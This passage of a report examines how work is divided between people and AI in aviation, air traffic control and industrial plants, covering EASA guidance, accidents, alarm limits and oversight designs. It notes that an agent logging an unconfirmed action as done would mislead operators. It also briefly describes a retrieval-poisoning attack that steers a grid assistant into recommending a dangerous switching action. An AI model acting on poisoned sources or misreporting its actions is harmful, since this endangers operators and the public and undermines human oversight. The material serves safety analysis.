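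At both Level 2A and Level 2B, the designer sets the full range of tasks the AI may ever be given. EASA calls this range the allocation scheme, and calls the tasks the AI has at a given moment the allocation pattern. For example, an AI that manages altitude might be allowed to use only the flaps, the engines and the autopilot. It might control all of these during the climb, but only the speed in cruise. At Level 2A the designer decides these changes beforehand, while at Level 2B the pilot and the AI can make them during the flight.

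A task can move between the person and the AI, but only one of them can control it at a time. In EASA's example of a descent, the AI manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it flies) and leaves the throttle alone. Dividing the tasks this way reduces the danger that each believes the other is in charge.

Giving the pilot and the AI separate tasks doesn't remove the danger, because the tasks can affect each other. If the pilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows down and the AI adds power. The pilot may then not notice how much power the manoeuvre is using until the engines reach their limit. The AI should therefore warn the pilot early, even though the throttle isn't the pilot's task. The China Airlines crew never got such a warning from their autopilot.

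### Explanations and operating conditions

Operational explainability is the AI's ability to give the person using it understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it reached a result, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. EASA separates this from the explanations that developers, certifiers and accident investigators need. An investigator may spend weeks finding out which inputs led a network to reject a landing, but a pilot with four seconds to decide needs a short reason immediately, such as "vehicle on runway".

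The time limit is the most useful part of the definition because a team can test it. The team can show a pilot the explanation for four seconds, hide it, and ask what the AI is about to do. They will learn more this way than by asking whether the pilot found the explanation clear.

The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system is meant to work, such as the weather, the geography and the state of the aircraft. The operational design domain describes the AI component's conditions in finer detail, so that developers know what data to collect. The limits on these conditions can depend on each other. A camera system that recognizes runways might work in 3 kilometres of visibility by day but need 5 kilometres at night. Two separate limits, "day or night" and "at least 3 kilometres", would wrongly allow it to operate at night in 4 kilometres of visibility.

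EASA requires applicants to analyse what happens when the AI receives data from outside these conditions, and to describe situations in which it performs badly. Pilots need the same information. They can't respect a limit of 5 kilometres at night unless the system alerts them that it has reached that limit.

### Limits on safety-critical uses

Aviation grades how dangerous a system's failure would be separately from its AI level. Equipment in aircraft gets a development assurance level, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and air traffic control software gets a software assurance level, where 1 is the strictest. An AI that only displays the airspeed has very little authority, but if nothing else displays it, a wrong figure could kill everyone on board.

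In Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept models trained on labelled examples, except at levels A and B for aircraft and levels 1 and 2 for air traffic control. It would accept models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D for aircraft and level 4 for air traffic control. The guidance did not cover models that learn by trial and error, models that keep learning in service, or Level 3 AI.

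EASA also ruled out lowering the assurance level of items inside the AI part of a system. Designers of conventional equipment can sometimes lower an item's level if an independent item would catch its failure.

These limits make sense given how little experience regulators have with learned systems, but they can also keep out an AI that would prevent more accidents than it caused.

### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

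On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person is present only remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). It also covers learning by trial and error and systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge. The consultation closed on 12 August.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters, describes two new forms of oversight, which EASA intends to satisfy the human oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system alerts them. With delegated oversight, an independent system does the watching that a person would otherwise do.

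Remote oversight depends on the operator being free when an alert comes. If one person oversees 20 drones, each drone raises an alert on average once every ten hours, and each alert takes five minutes to deal with, the operator is busy for about ten minutes an hour. While they deal with one drone, there is about a 15% chance that another will raise an alert. A storm could trigger alerts from several drones at once, so the real figure could be much higher. The design has to include something safe for the second drone to do while it waits.

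Delegated oversight avoids the problem of human attention, but the overseeing system may share the AI's errors. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous error on one flight in 10,000 and the overseer misses 1% of dangerous errors. If the two fail independently, one flight in a million has a dangerous error that the overseer misses. If a sensor that both systems use causes a tenth of the AI's errors, and the overseer misses all of those, the rate rises to about 11 in a million. The overseer therefore needs its own sensors and, if it also learns from data, its own training data. A machine overseer probably cannot satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires oversight by natural persons.

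The essay also describes a proposal to give AI systems credit for a "net safety benefit". Regulators have traditionally asked what happens when equipment fails, without counting the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for a required assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures and could not take the level below a fixed minimum.

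Suppose a landing AI would prevent 20 accidents in 10 million landings and cause two. Counting only the two could keep a valuable system out of use. Automatic ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft shows that such systems are possible. But lower assurance makes the number of accidents the AI would cause less certain. If weaker checks let through errors that caused 12 accidents, the AI would still do more good than harm, but with 25 it would do more harm than good, and accidents this rare take years to count. Giving credit for the expected benefit seems reasonable if the evidence comes from service and not from the applicant's forecast. The essay reports that EASA would also let systems gather real-world data in "shadow operations", which could supply some of that evidence.

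### The proposed rule and the pilots' objection

Concept papers are not binding, so EASA is also writing rules. On 10 November 2025 it published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each part of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

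In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal limits how critical an AI's function may be and does not allow the AI to learn during operation. Pilots therefore get a system whose behaviour stays the same from one flight to the next. Developers can still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It took a similar position with the international pilots' federation (IFALPA) in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but their objection should be considered on its merits. Level 2B gives an AI some authority that the pilot has to supervise,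 and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect people to supervise it well.

Always giving humans the final say can be dangerous too. In July 2002 two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in Germany. A controller told one crew to descend, while their collision avoidance equipment told them to climb. They followed the controller. The other crew also descended, as their own equipment instructed, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Crews now have to follow the equipment when it contradicts a controller. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but the equipment's instruction takes priority because the equipment uses more current information and coordinates the two aircraft. It follows fixed rules, so its record doesn't show that a learned system would deserve the same priority.

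### The Boeing 737 MAX

EASA's classification applies only to systems that contain a learned model. Neither the 737 MAX nor the aircraft on Air France flight 447 had one, but both cases are still good tests of the rules for dividing work and designing feedback.

The MAX's software lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail, which pilots also adjust to keep the aircraft balanced. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time. On the flight that crashed in Indonesia, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high.

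This broke the rule that nobody should have more authority than ability. Software that can't distinguish a real stall from a broken sensor shouldn't be able to push the nose down repeatedly. If a sensor failed in this way once every 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure), a fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about nine false activations a year. Comparing the aircraft's two sensors would prevent most of these. Boeing's later redesign compares the sensors and limits how far the software can move the tail.

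The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software also broke the rule that only one party should control a task at a time. When the pilots raised the nose with switches on the control wheel, the software paused for five seconds and then lowered it again. This happened more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610. A better design would have stopped the software once a pilot corrected it and alerted the crew that it had stopped.

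The feedback failed as well. The pilots' manuals did not mention the software, and the warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. In the real flights, the crews also had to deal with false warnings about speed and stalling. EASA now suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which it was not on the MAX.

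Better information alone might not have prevented the second crash. The Ethiopian crew had been told about the software after the first accident, and they switched off the motor that moved the tail. But the hand wheel for moving the tail was too hard to turn at the speed they were flying. They later switched the motor back on, and the software lowered the nose again. They knew roughly what was wrong and had the authority to stop it, but they had no workable way to recover.

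Pilots could in principle intervene in everything the software did, as EASA requires at Level 2. But the first crew had less chance to supervise it than a drone operator at Level 3A, who at least gets an alert. An assessor should therefore base the level on what crews manage to do in a simulator, not on which switches the cockpit has.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice blocked the probes that measure its speed. The autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

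The transfer of control gave the crew no time to prepare. The AI in the heater example keeps working until the operator confirms the takeover, but an autopilot can't safely keep relying on false airspeed readings. The autopilot could perhaps have held the nose angle and engine power roughly constant for a minute while the crew worked out what was happening. The probes recovered within about that time, so the aircraft needed little more than steady flying.

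The feedback made the diagnosis harder. The French accident investigators (the BEA) found that the cockpit did not clearly show that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. The crew saw a list of functions that had stopped working, but no indication of what linked the failures. The flight controls had also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. This was particularly dangerous because a pull on the stick that the computers would normally have limited could now stall the aircraft.

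The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back, so the crew heard an alarm for the correct action and none for the wrong one. If a warning stops because its data has become unreliable, the system should display a message saying so, because crews can otherwise mistake the silence for a sign that the aircraft is safe.

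The two co-pilots also broke the rule about one party per task, which EASA wrote for people and AI but which evidently matters between people too. Both moved their control sticks at times. The sticks were not mechanically linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. At one point the first pilot took control back without saying so.

The design was not the only cause of the accident. Other crews lost their speed readings in similar aircraft and kept control. The investigators also found that the co-pilots had not practised manual flying at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, the skill that Bainbridge warned automation would weaken.

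### One pilot in the cruise

Long flights now normally carry at least three pilots, so that two can stay at the controls while another rests. Some manufacturers would like to carry only two, who would take turns resting during the cruise and leave one alone in the cockpit. EASA commissioned research on the idea and reported in 2025 that, with current cockpits, this arrangement could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

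The research pointed to fatigue, slow thinking after sudden waking, the loss of one pilot's checks on the other, and the possibility that the lone pilot collapses without anyone noticing. The cockpit is also empty whenever the lone pilot uses the toilet.

Two pilots were at the controls of Flight 447 when the autopilot disconnected. The captain came back about a minute and a half later, too late to understand what was happening. If a resting pilot needs 30 seconds to wake, 60 to reach the seat and three minutes to understand the situation, the total is four and a half minutes, longer than that whole emergency lasted. The automation would have to keep the aircraft safe for that long, during the kind of failure that causes automation to disconnect.

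EASA's finding is about missing evidence, so it doesn't prove that a lone pilot would be dangerous in every future cockpit. A system that detects pilot incapacity and can land the aircraft, as Garmin's does in small aircraft, would remove one of the objections. A virtual co-pilot might replace some of the cross-checking. But current limits on using machine learning in critical functions would keep it out of those where a lone pilot would need it most.

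### A worked allocation for arriving aircraft

Controllers who bring aircraft in to land have more time than pilots in an emergency, but they can't pause the traffic. Suppose an airport lands 36 aircraft an hour on one runway, and an AI puts them in order from 40 minutes before landing. It then has 24 aircraft in its sequence. (The figures are invented.)

An order that keeps changing would be the greatest nuisance, and Larwood and colleagues identified it as a reason controllers might ignore such a system. If the AI recalculated every 30 seconds and changed the order each time, a controller who needed 20 seconds to understand each change would spend 40 minutes of every hour following the changes. If the AI changed the order only when that would save at least two minutes of total delay, and did so 12 times an hour, the controller would spend four minutes.

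Late changes need a limit too, because each one takes 105 seconds, before allowing for a busy radio: 20 for the controller to understand the proposal, 10 to decide, 15 to give the instruction and hear the pilot repeat it, and 60 for the aircraft to slow down or turn. The AI could therefore reorder distant aircraft by itself, ask for approval from 20 minutes before landing, and make no proposals in the last five. If the controller fixes an aircraft's place in the landing order, the AI should leave it there, so that the two don't keep reversing each other's decisions.

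Under EASA's rule for doubtful cases, the designer should assume that the AI is Level 2A, because it reorders distant aircraft without approval, even though one could argue that it is only Level 1B because it never speaks to a pilot. A separate conventional alert, not the AI, has to keep the aircraft apart, since software whose failure could cause a collision would probably need an assurance level that EASA does not yet accept for AI.

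If the AI fails, the controllers might manage only 30 landings an hour. After one hour, six aircraft would be waiting, and the last would land about 12 minutes late. After two hours, 12 would be waiting, the delay would be 24 minutes, and all of them would have less fuel. Someone therefore has to slow aircraft that are further out soon after the failure, and controllers have to practise working without the AI. The team should simulate this failure, along with a fuel emergency during a busy hour. The levels in the table are again Sheridan and Verplank's.

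| Function | What the AI does | What people do | Feedback between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting arrival times | Updates every aircraft's time from radar, wind and flight plans | The controller can correct a time | Each time has a range; the AI marks missing or old data |
| Ordering aircraft more than 20 minutes out | Changes the order and reports it (level 7) | The controller can reverse any change or fix an aircraft's place | The screen highlights the change and the delay it saves |
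| Ordering aircraft 5 to 20 minutes out | Suggests one change and makes it if approved (level 5) | The controller decides | The AI gives the reason, such as "larger gap needed behind heavy aircraft"; the controller can reply "runway inspection at 14:10" |
| Ordering aircraft in the last 5 minutes | Makes no suggestions (level 1) | The controller decides | The screen shows the fixed order |
| Instructing pilots | Nothing | The controller speaks; the pilot repeats the instruction and can refuse it if it is unsafe | The controller enters what the pilot agreed to, so that the AI's plan stays correct |
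| Fitting in an emergency | Shows two or three possible places and which aircraft each would delay (level 3) | The controller chooses; a colleague takes over some of the other aircraft | The emergency stays marked until the aircraft has landed |
| Keeping aircraft apart | Nothing; a separate conventional system warns of conflicts | The controller separates the aircraft; crews follow their own collision avoidance equipment if it contradicts the controller | The warning names both aircraft and does not depend on the AI |
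| Working outside the AI's tested conditions | Stops changing the order and alerts the controller | The controller takes over and the supervisor reduces the flow of traffic | The last order stays on the screen with the time it was calculated |

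## Applying the frameworks in industrial control

Unlike a flight crew, operators of a chemical plant can usually stop the process. If something seems wrong with a tank of hot liquid, they can cut off the steam and let it cool. But these plants run day and night for months, and a shutdown can spoil the product and lose days of output. Restarting is also one of the more dangerous operations at a plant.

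Suppose a shutdown costs $500,000, an explosion would cost $200 million, and a strange reading means a 1% chance of an explosion. Shutting down is right because it avoids an expected loss of $2 million. But 99 out of 100 such shutdowns will look unnecessary afterwards, so an operator who fears blame may wait. This is a good reason not to let the last chance to shut down depend on human or AI judgement.

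Stopping a process does less to make it safe in other industries. Nuclear fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat just after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor needs cooling long after a shutdown. Disconnecting an overloaded power line shifts its current to other lines, which may then overload too.

Faults can spread this way quickly. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, and for more than an hour nobody there realized it. Meanwhile, power lines were sagging into trees and disconnecting. Shortly after 4 p.m. a major line disconnected under the extra load, and the failure then spread too fast for anyone to keep up. Within about seven minutes it had reached much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, leaving some 50 million people without power. Investigators concluded that the operators could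 probably have prevented this by cutting power to some customers around Cleveland before that line disconnected.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms, but having too many is a more common problem, because one failed pump can set off pressure, level and temperature alarms on everything connected to it. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or about one every 2.4 seconds.

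In the process industry, guidance from the British-based users' association EEMUA and the International Society of Automation sets about six alarms an hour as acceptable for one operator and about 12 as the most they can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

An AI that looks for early signs of faults can use up most of this allowance by itself. If it checks 200 pieces of equipment once an hour with a specificity of 98%, it will raise about four false alarms an hour, two thirds of the acceptable total. If faults are rare, most of its warnings will also be false, as in the earlier alarm example.

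During an alarm flood, AI could also work out that 40 alarms probably come from one pump and put that pump at the top of the list. It should group the other 39 alarms under it instead of deleting them, because one may come from a separate fault.

### Layers of protection

Engineers assume that control systems and operators will sometimes fail, so they add further protection. In *Functional Safety* (2026), a textbook chapter, Lundteigen describes safety measures as "built on top" of ordinary process control, to deal with hazards that it does not adequately control. A typical plant has these layers:

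| Layer | What it does | Where AI could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process control | Keeps temperature, pressure and level near their targets | It can choose targets or move valves within fixed limits |
| Operator response to alarms | A person corrects what the control system has not | It can suggest causes but must not silence alarms |
| Independent safety system | Uses its own sensors, logic and valves to put the process in a safe state | Normally nowhere |
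| Physical protection | Relief valves release pressure, and walls contain spills | Nowhere |

Layer of protection analysis estimates how much safety these layers provide together. Suppose ordinary control fails dangerously once in ten years, the operator fails to correct one such failure in ten, and the safety system fails one time in 100. Without the physical protection, an accident should happen once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year).

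Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose one temperature sensor supplies the AI, the alarm and the safety system, and once in 100 years it gets stuck at a normal reading while the temperature climbs. The AI adds heat, no alarm sounds and the safety system does nothing. An accident would then happen about once a century, even though each layer, assessed separately, would look as reliable as if it had its own sensor.

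An AI can also make accidents more likely without sharing any equipment with the safety system. If it saves energy by running the process closer to its limits, and dangerous deviations rise from one every ten years to one a year, accidents become ten times as frequent. The team therefore has to count how often the safety system is needed once the AI is in use, as well as check that it still works.

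### Why the last layer stays separate

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on active systems, such as automatic shutdowns, to work when a hazard arises. The main international standard for it, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels for how reliable these systems must be. At level 1, a system that rarely has to act may fail on up to one demand in ten, and each higher level lowers that limit tenfold.

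At level 2, the system must fail on fewer than one demand in 100. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this from experience alone would take about 300 real demands without a failure, or 3,000 years at one demand every ten years. Engineers instead use parts with known failure rates, test them regularly and check the logic against written requirements. This approach suits a simple rule such as "close the steam valve at 130°C", but not a learned model, because it has no written rule to check.

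Engineers once had similar doubts about all software. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists preferred electrical relays, whose behaviour they could see and verify. They worried that software could hide faults for years and that a change might introduce new ones. Industry responded by developing methods for safety software, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. Learned models may eventually become accepted in the same way, but the precedent is a reason to develop safety methods for them before relying on them.

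*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III.

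A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The draft scope on the website of BSI, the British standards body, covers class I software algorithms, and class II algorithms if developers also meet the requirements of a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III algorithms.

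The companion specification is still unfinished. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the specification's third part, which contains examples. BSI describes a planned scope that again includes conventional safety functions protecting a system that uses AI. For now, that arrangement is much easier to justify. A team that wants a large neural network to decide when to shut down a plant would have to show that the network belongs in class II and then meet requirements that are not yet final.

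### Three Mile Island

People can still interfere with a safety system that is kept separate from the AI, as an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open.

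A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The valve hadn't moved, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, which could have revealed the leak, but the valve had leaked slightly for weeks and the operators were used to high readings there. More than 100 alarms also went off in the first few minutes.

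Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators cut back the flow because they took another gauge to mean that the system already held too much water. About half of the reactor core melted.

Designers should display a valve's measured position, and show any command separately until a sensor confirms that the valve has moved as commanded. The same rule matters for AI. If an agent sends a close command and logs "valve closed", both the operator and the agent may later treat that entry as evidence that the valve closed. The log should read "close command sent, position not confirmed".

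The accident is also an example of a harmful override. The automatic system responded correctly, but the operators overrode it because the information in the control room was misleading.

### What nuclear regulators ask for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses a guide, NUREG-0711, to review how a plant's designers divide the work. Applicants analyse the functions that keep the plant safe and explain why they assigned each one to people, to automation or to both. The analysis must include the work that automation creates, such as monitoring an automatic function and taking over if it fails. This answers part of Dekker and Woods's objection, since the review doesn't treat the operators' job as whatever remains after automation.

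Applicants then analyse the operators' tasks, staffing, displays, procedures and training. Finally, crews work through realistic emergencies in a simulator to validate the whole design. If ten crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The written reasons for the allocation matter too, because simulator trials can reveal a bad allocation but can't prove that one is good.

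Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly expects designers to justify how they allocate safety actions and to rely on people as little as possible to reach a safe state. British designers have traditionally aimed for plants that need no operator action for 30 minutes after a fault. This aim is stricter than the time-budget test, under which a designer can rely on an operator who has one second to spare.

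An AI that diagnoses leaks would be a useful test of these rules. Its designers would have to explain who looks for a leak when the AI finds none, and crews would have to handle a simulated leak that the AI misses.

### The Eneos plant

At least one chemical plant already uses a learned model to control valves. Eneos Materials makes ingredients for synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them. They did this about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how an AI from Yokogawa took over this job.

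The AI learned by trial and error to earn a high score, a method called reinforcement learning. Engineers trained it on a simulator built from plant data, so its errors in training harmed nobody. They retrained it whenever they could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear saving in energy. For the next six months it only gave advice, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. The AI controlled the valves itself only after those six months.

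The AI could set only the two valves, within limits that engineers had written as rules. Conventional controllers continued to handle the tasks they already did well, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control. The existing alarms and interlocks, which automatically block or stop dangerous operations, stayed active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at Eneos, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier."

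In early 2022 the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard product. Operators adjusting it every 15 minutes would have made about 3,360 adjustments in that time. After a trial of almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) and Eneos announced that the plant had formally adopted the AI, and that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. The AI has run for more than four years, and Sakura reports no problems caused by the model.

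These results come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the *Control Global* article. But they are believable, because the task was narrow and the operators' old settings give a clear comparison. They are weaker evidence about safety. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so even a perfect record would rule out only failure rates higher than about one every 16 months. That could be enough for a safety layer with others behind it, but not for the last layer.

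It is also unclear whether the operators could still do the job manually. Yokogawa counts the end of manual adjustments as a benefit, and Eneos mentions the retirement of experienced staff as a reason to automate. Bainbridge worried about this combination, in which operators lose both manual practice and experienced colleagues.

### Advice for grid operators

Grid operators can choose from many more actions than the operators of one column. They can reroute current, change power stations' output, use batteries or cut off customers. They normally search for a solution by hand and check it in a simulation, as Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*.

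Each possible action has what Mussi and colleagues call a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes, and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output. The operator has to decide within eight minutes. If the operator needs five minutes to understand the problem and choose, an alert has to arrive within the first three. Rerouting current might take only two minutes, which leaves more time to decide, but it may not relieve the line enough.

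If an AI assistant spends ten minutes looking for a solution before reporting failure, it is therefore too late for the operator to use the power station. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes an assistant that Antoine Marot and colleagues designed to avoid this. It sends an alarm ahead of time when it has low confidence in its own action. Marot's team also ran a competition in which each alarm used up part of the operator's limited attention, so an agent that raised too many alarms could use it all up before a real emergency.

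This is deferral with a deadline. Like other forms of deferral, it fails when the AI is confident but wrong, so the ordinary overload alarms should stay active.

GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as the first AI decision tool in the control room of a transmission operator, shows several options with the evidence for and against each, so the operator can weigh them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. This design fits what Zhang found with pilots, but an operator with three minutes left may not have time to compare five options. GridOptions seems best suited to problems that operators can foresee hours ahead.

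### Government guidance on AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, issued joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary, but it says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

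The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI changes how equipment runs, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person must step in. They also advise owners to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Eneos's use of AI seems consistent with this advice because engineers set the limits beforehand and operators can stop the AI, although nobody approves each valve movement.

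To counter overreliance and loss of skill, CISA and the other agencies recommend training people to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration sensor readings or their own observations.

To guard against attackers, the agencies prefer plants to send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. An AI that predicts when a generator will need repair can work this way, because a person can read its advice and schedule the work. An AI that moves valves needs a connection back in, so the owner has to protect that connection and make sure the safety system doesn't depend on it.

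### Faster action and human authority

The strongest argument for letting machines act alone is that people sometimes react too slowly to affect the outcome. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *SoK*, a review of 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure: "nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during incidents", because operators rely too much on AI, can't see how it reached its output, or can't keep up with it.

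In one scenario, a grid assistant looks up answers in engineering manuals and maintenance records. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is dangerous but looks routine. The operator, who is short of time and tired of alarms, approves it. The attacker has effectively made the decision, even though a human approved every action.

The review is a qualitative synthesis, and only 40 of its sources address who has control. Thapa and colleagues caution that such counts measure how much researchers have written about a problem, not how often it occurs. Three Mile Island and the 2003 blackout make the general finding plausible, though neither involved AI.

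When people can't exercise their authority in time, it need not pass to an AI. A fixed automatic shutdown also acts faster than a person, and engineers can check its rule. However, fast automatic action can spread a fault. In 2003, an automatic relay disconnected an overloaded major power line in Ohio, which protected the line but set off a cascade of outages. Thapa and colleagues warn that protective AI could amplify disturbances in a similar way, although they found little direct evidence about how AI failures spread between systems.

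The case for letting AI act alone is stronger when no fixed rule can choose the action and the operator has run out of time to decide. In the example of the overloaded line, the AI could show its preferred action immediately and carry it out after eight minutes if the operator has neither objected nor chosen another. Before the AI acts, a separate simulation would have to confirm that the action does not overload any other line. This arrangement lets the operator decide while there is time and prevents a blackout if the operator does not respond.

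### A worked allocation for a distillation column

Suppose an AI sets the target temperature at the bottom of a column, which is normally 110°C. (The figures are invented.) Every 15 minutes it can move the target by up to 0.5°C, but only within the range 105°C to 115°C. An alarm sounds if the temperature reaches 120°C, and an independent safety system cuts off the steam at 130°C.

If the steam valve sticks open, the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, so the operator has five minutes between the alarm and the shutdown. The operator needs 30 seconds to notice the alarm, two minutes to understand the problem, and 30 seconds to close a second valve. The column then takes a minute to respond, which leaves one minute to spare. In an alarm flood, understanding the problem might take four minutes instead of two, and the operator would be a minute too late. The safety system would then shut the column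 down, which is expensive but safe.

The owner might want to let the AI go up to 119°C to improve the product. Ordinary fluctuations of a degree or two would then keep setting off the alarm, and the operator would learn to ignore it. Like the heater's AI, this one needs approval once its small changes add up, in this case to 2°C in a shift.

The column also has a less disruptive safe state than a full shutdown. Operators can reduce the heat and return all the condensed vapour to the column, which then makes no product but stays warm and ready to restart. The table uses Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

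| Function | What the AI does | What people do | What the AI cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | Compares 60 sensors and flags any that disagree | The operator can open any reading and tell the AI to ignore a sensor | The safety system's own temperature sensors |
| Small changes of target | Makes them and reports them (level 7) | The operator can reverse them or fix the target | Separate software enforces the range and the 0.5°C step |
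| Changes beyond 2°C in a shift | Suggests one and makes it if approved (level 5) | The operator compares the forecasts with and without it | The same range applies after approval |
| Moving the steam valve | Nothing | The operator can take manual control | A conventional controller follows the target; the screen shows the valve's measured position |
| Responding to alarms | Groups related alarms and suggests a cause (level 4) | The operator decides and acts | Alarm limits, and the power to silence or delete an alarm |
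| Start-up, shutdown and unfamiliar feedstock | Nothing (level 1) | Operators follow the written procedure | The AI's connection to the controller is off |
| Low confidence or lost data | Alerts the operator and stops changing the target | The operator takes over or puts the column on hold | After ten minutes without a reply, conventional logic puts the column on hold |
| Cutting off steam at 130°C | Nothing | The operator can shut down earlier but cannot block the cut-off | The whole safety system, including its logic and valve |
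| Updating the model | Nothing; it does not learn during operation | Engineers test each version in a simulator, then operators review its advice before it takes control | The previous version stays available |
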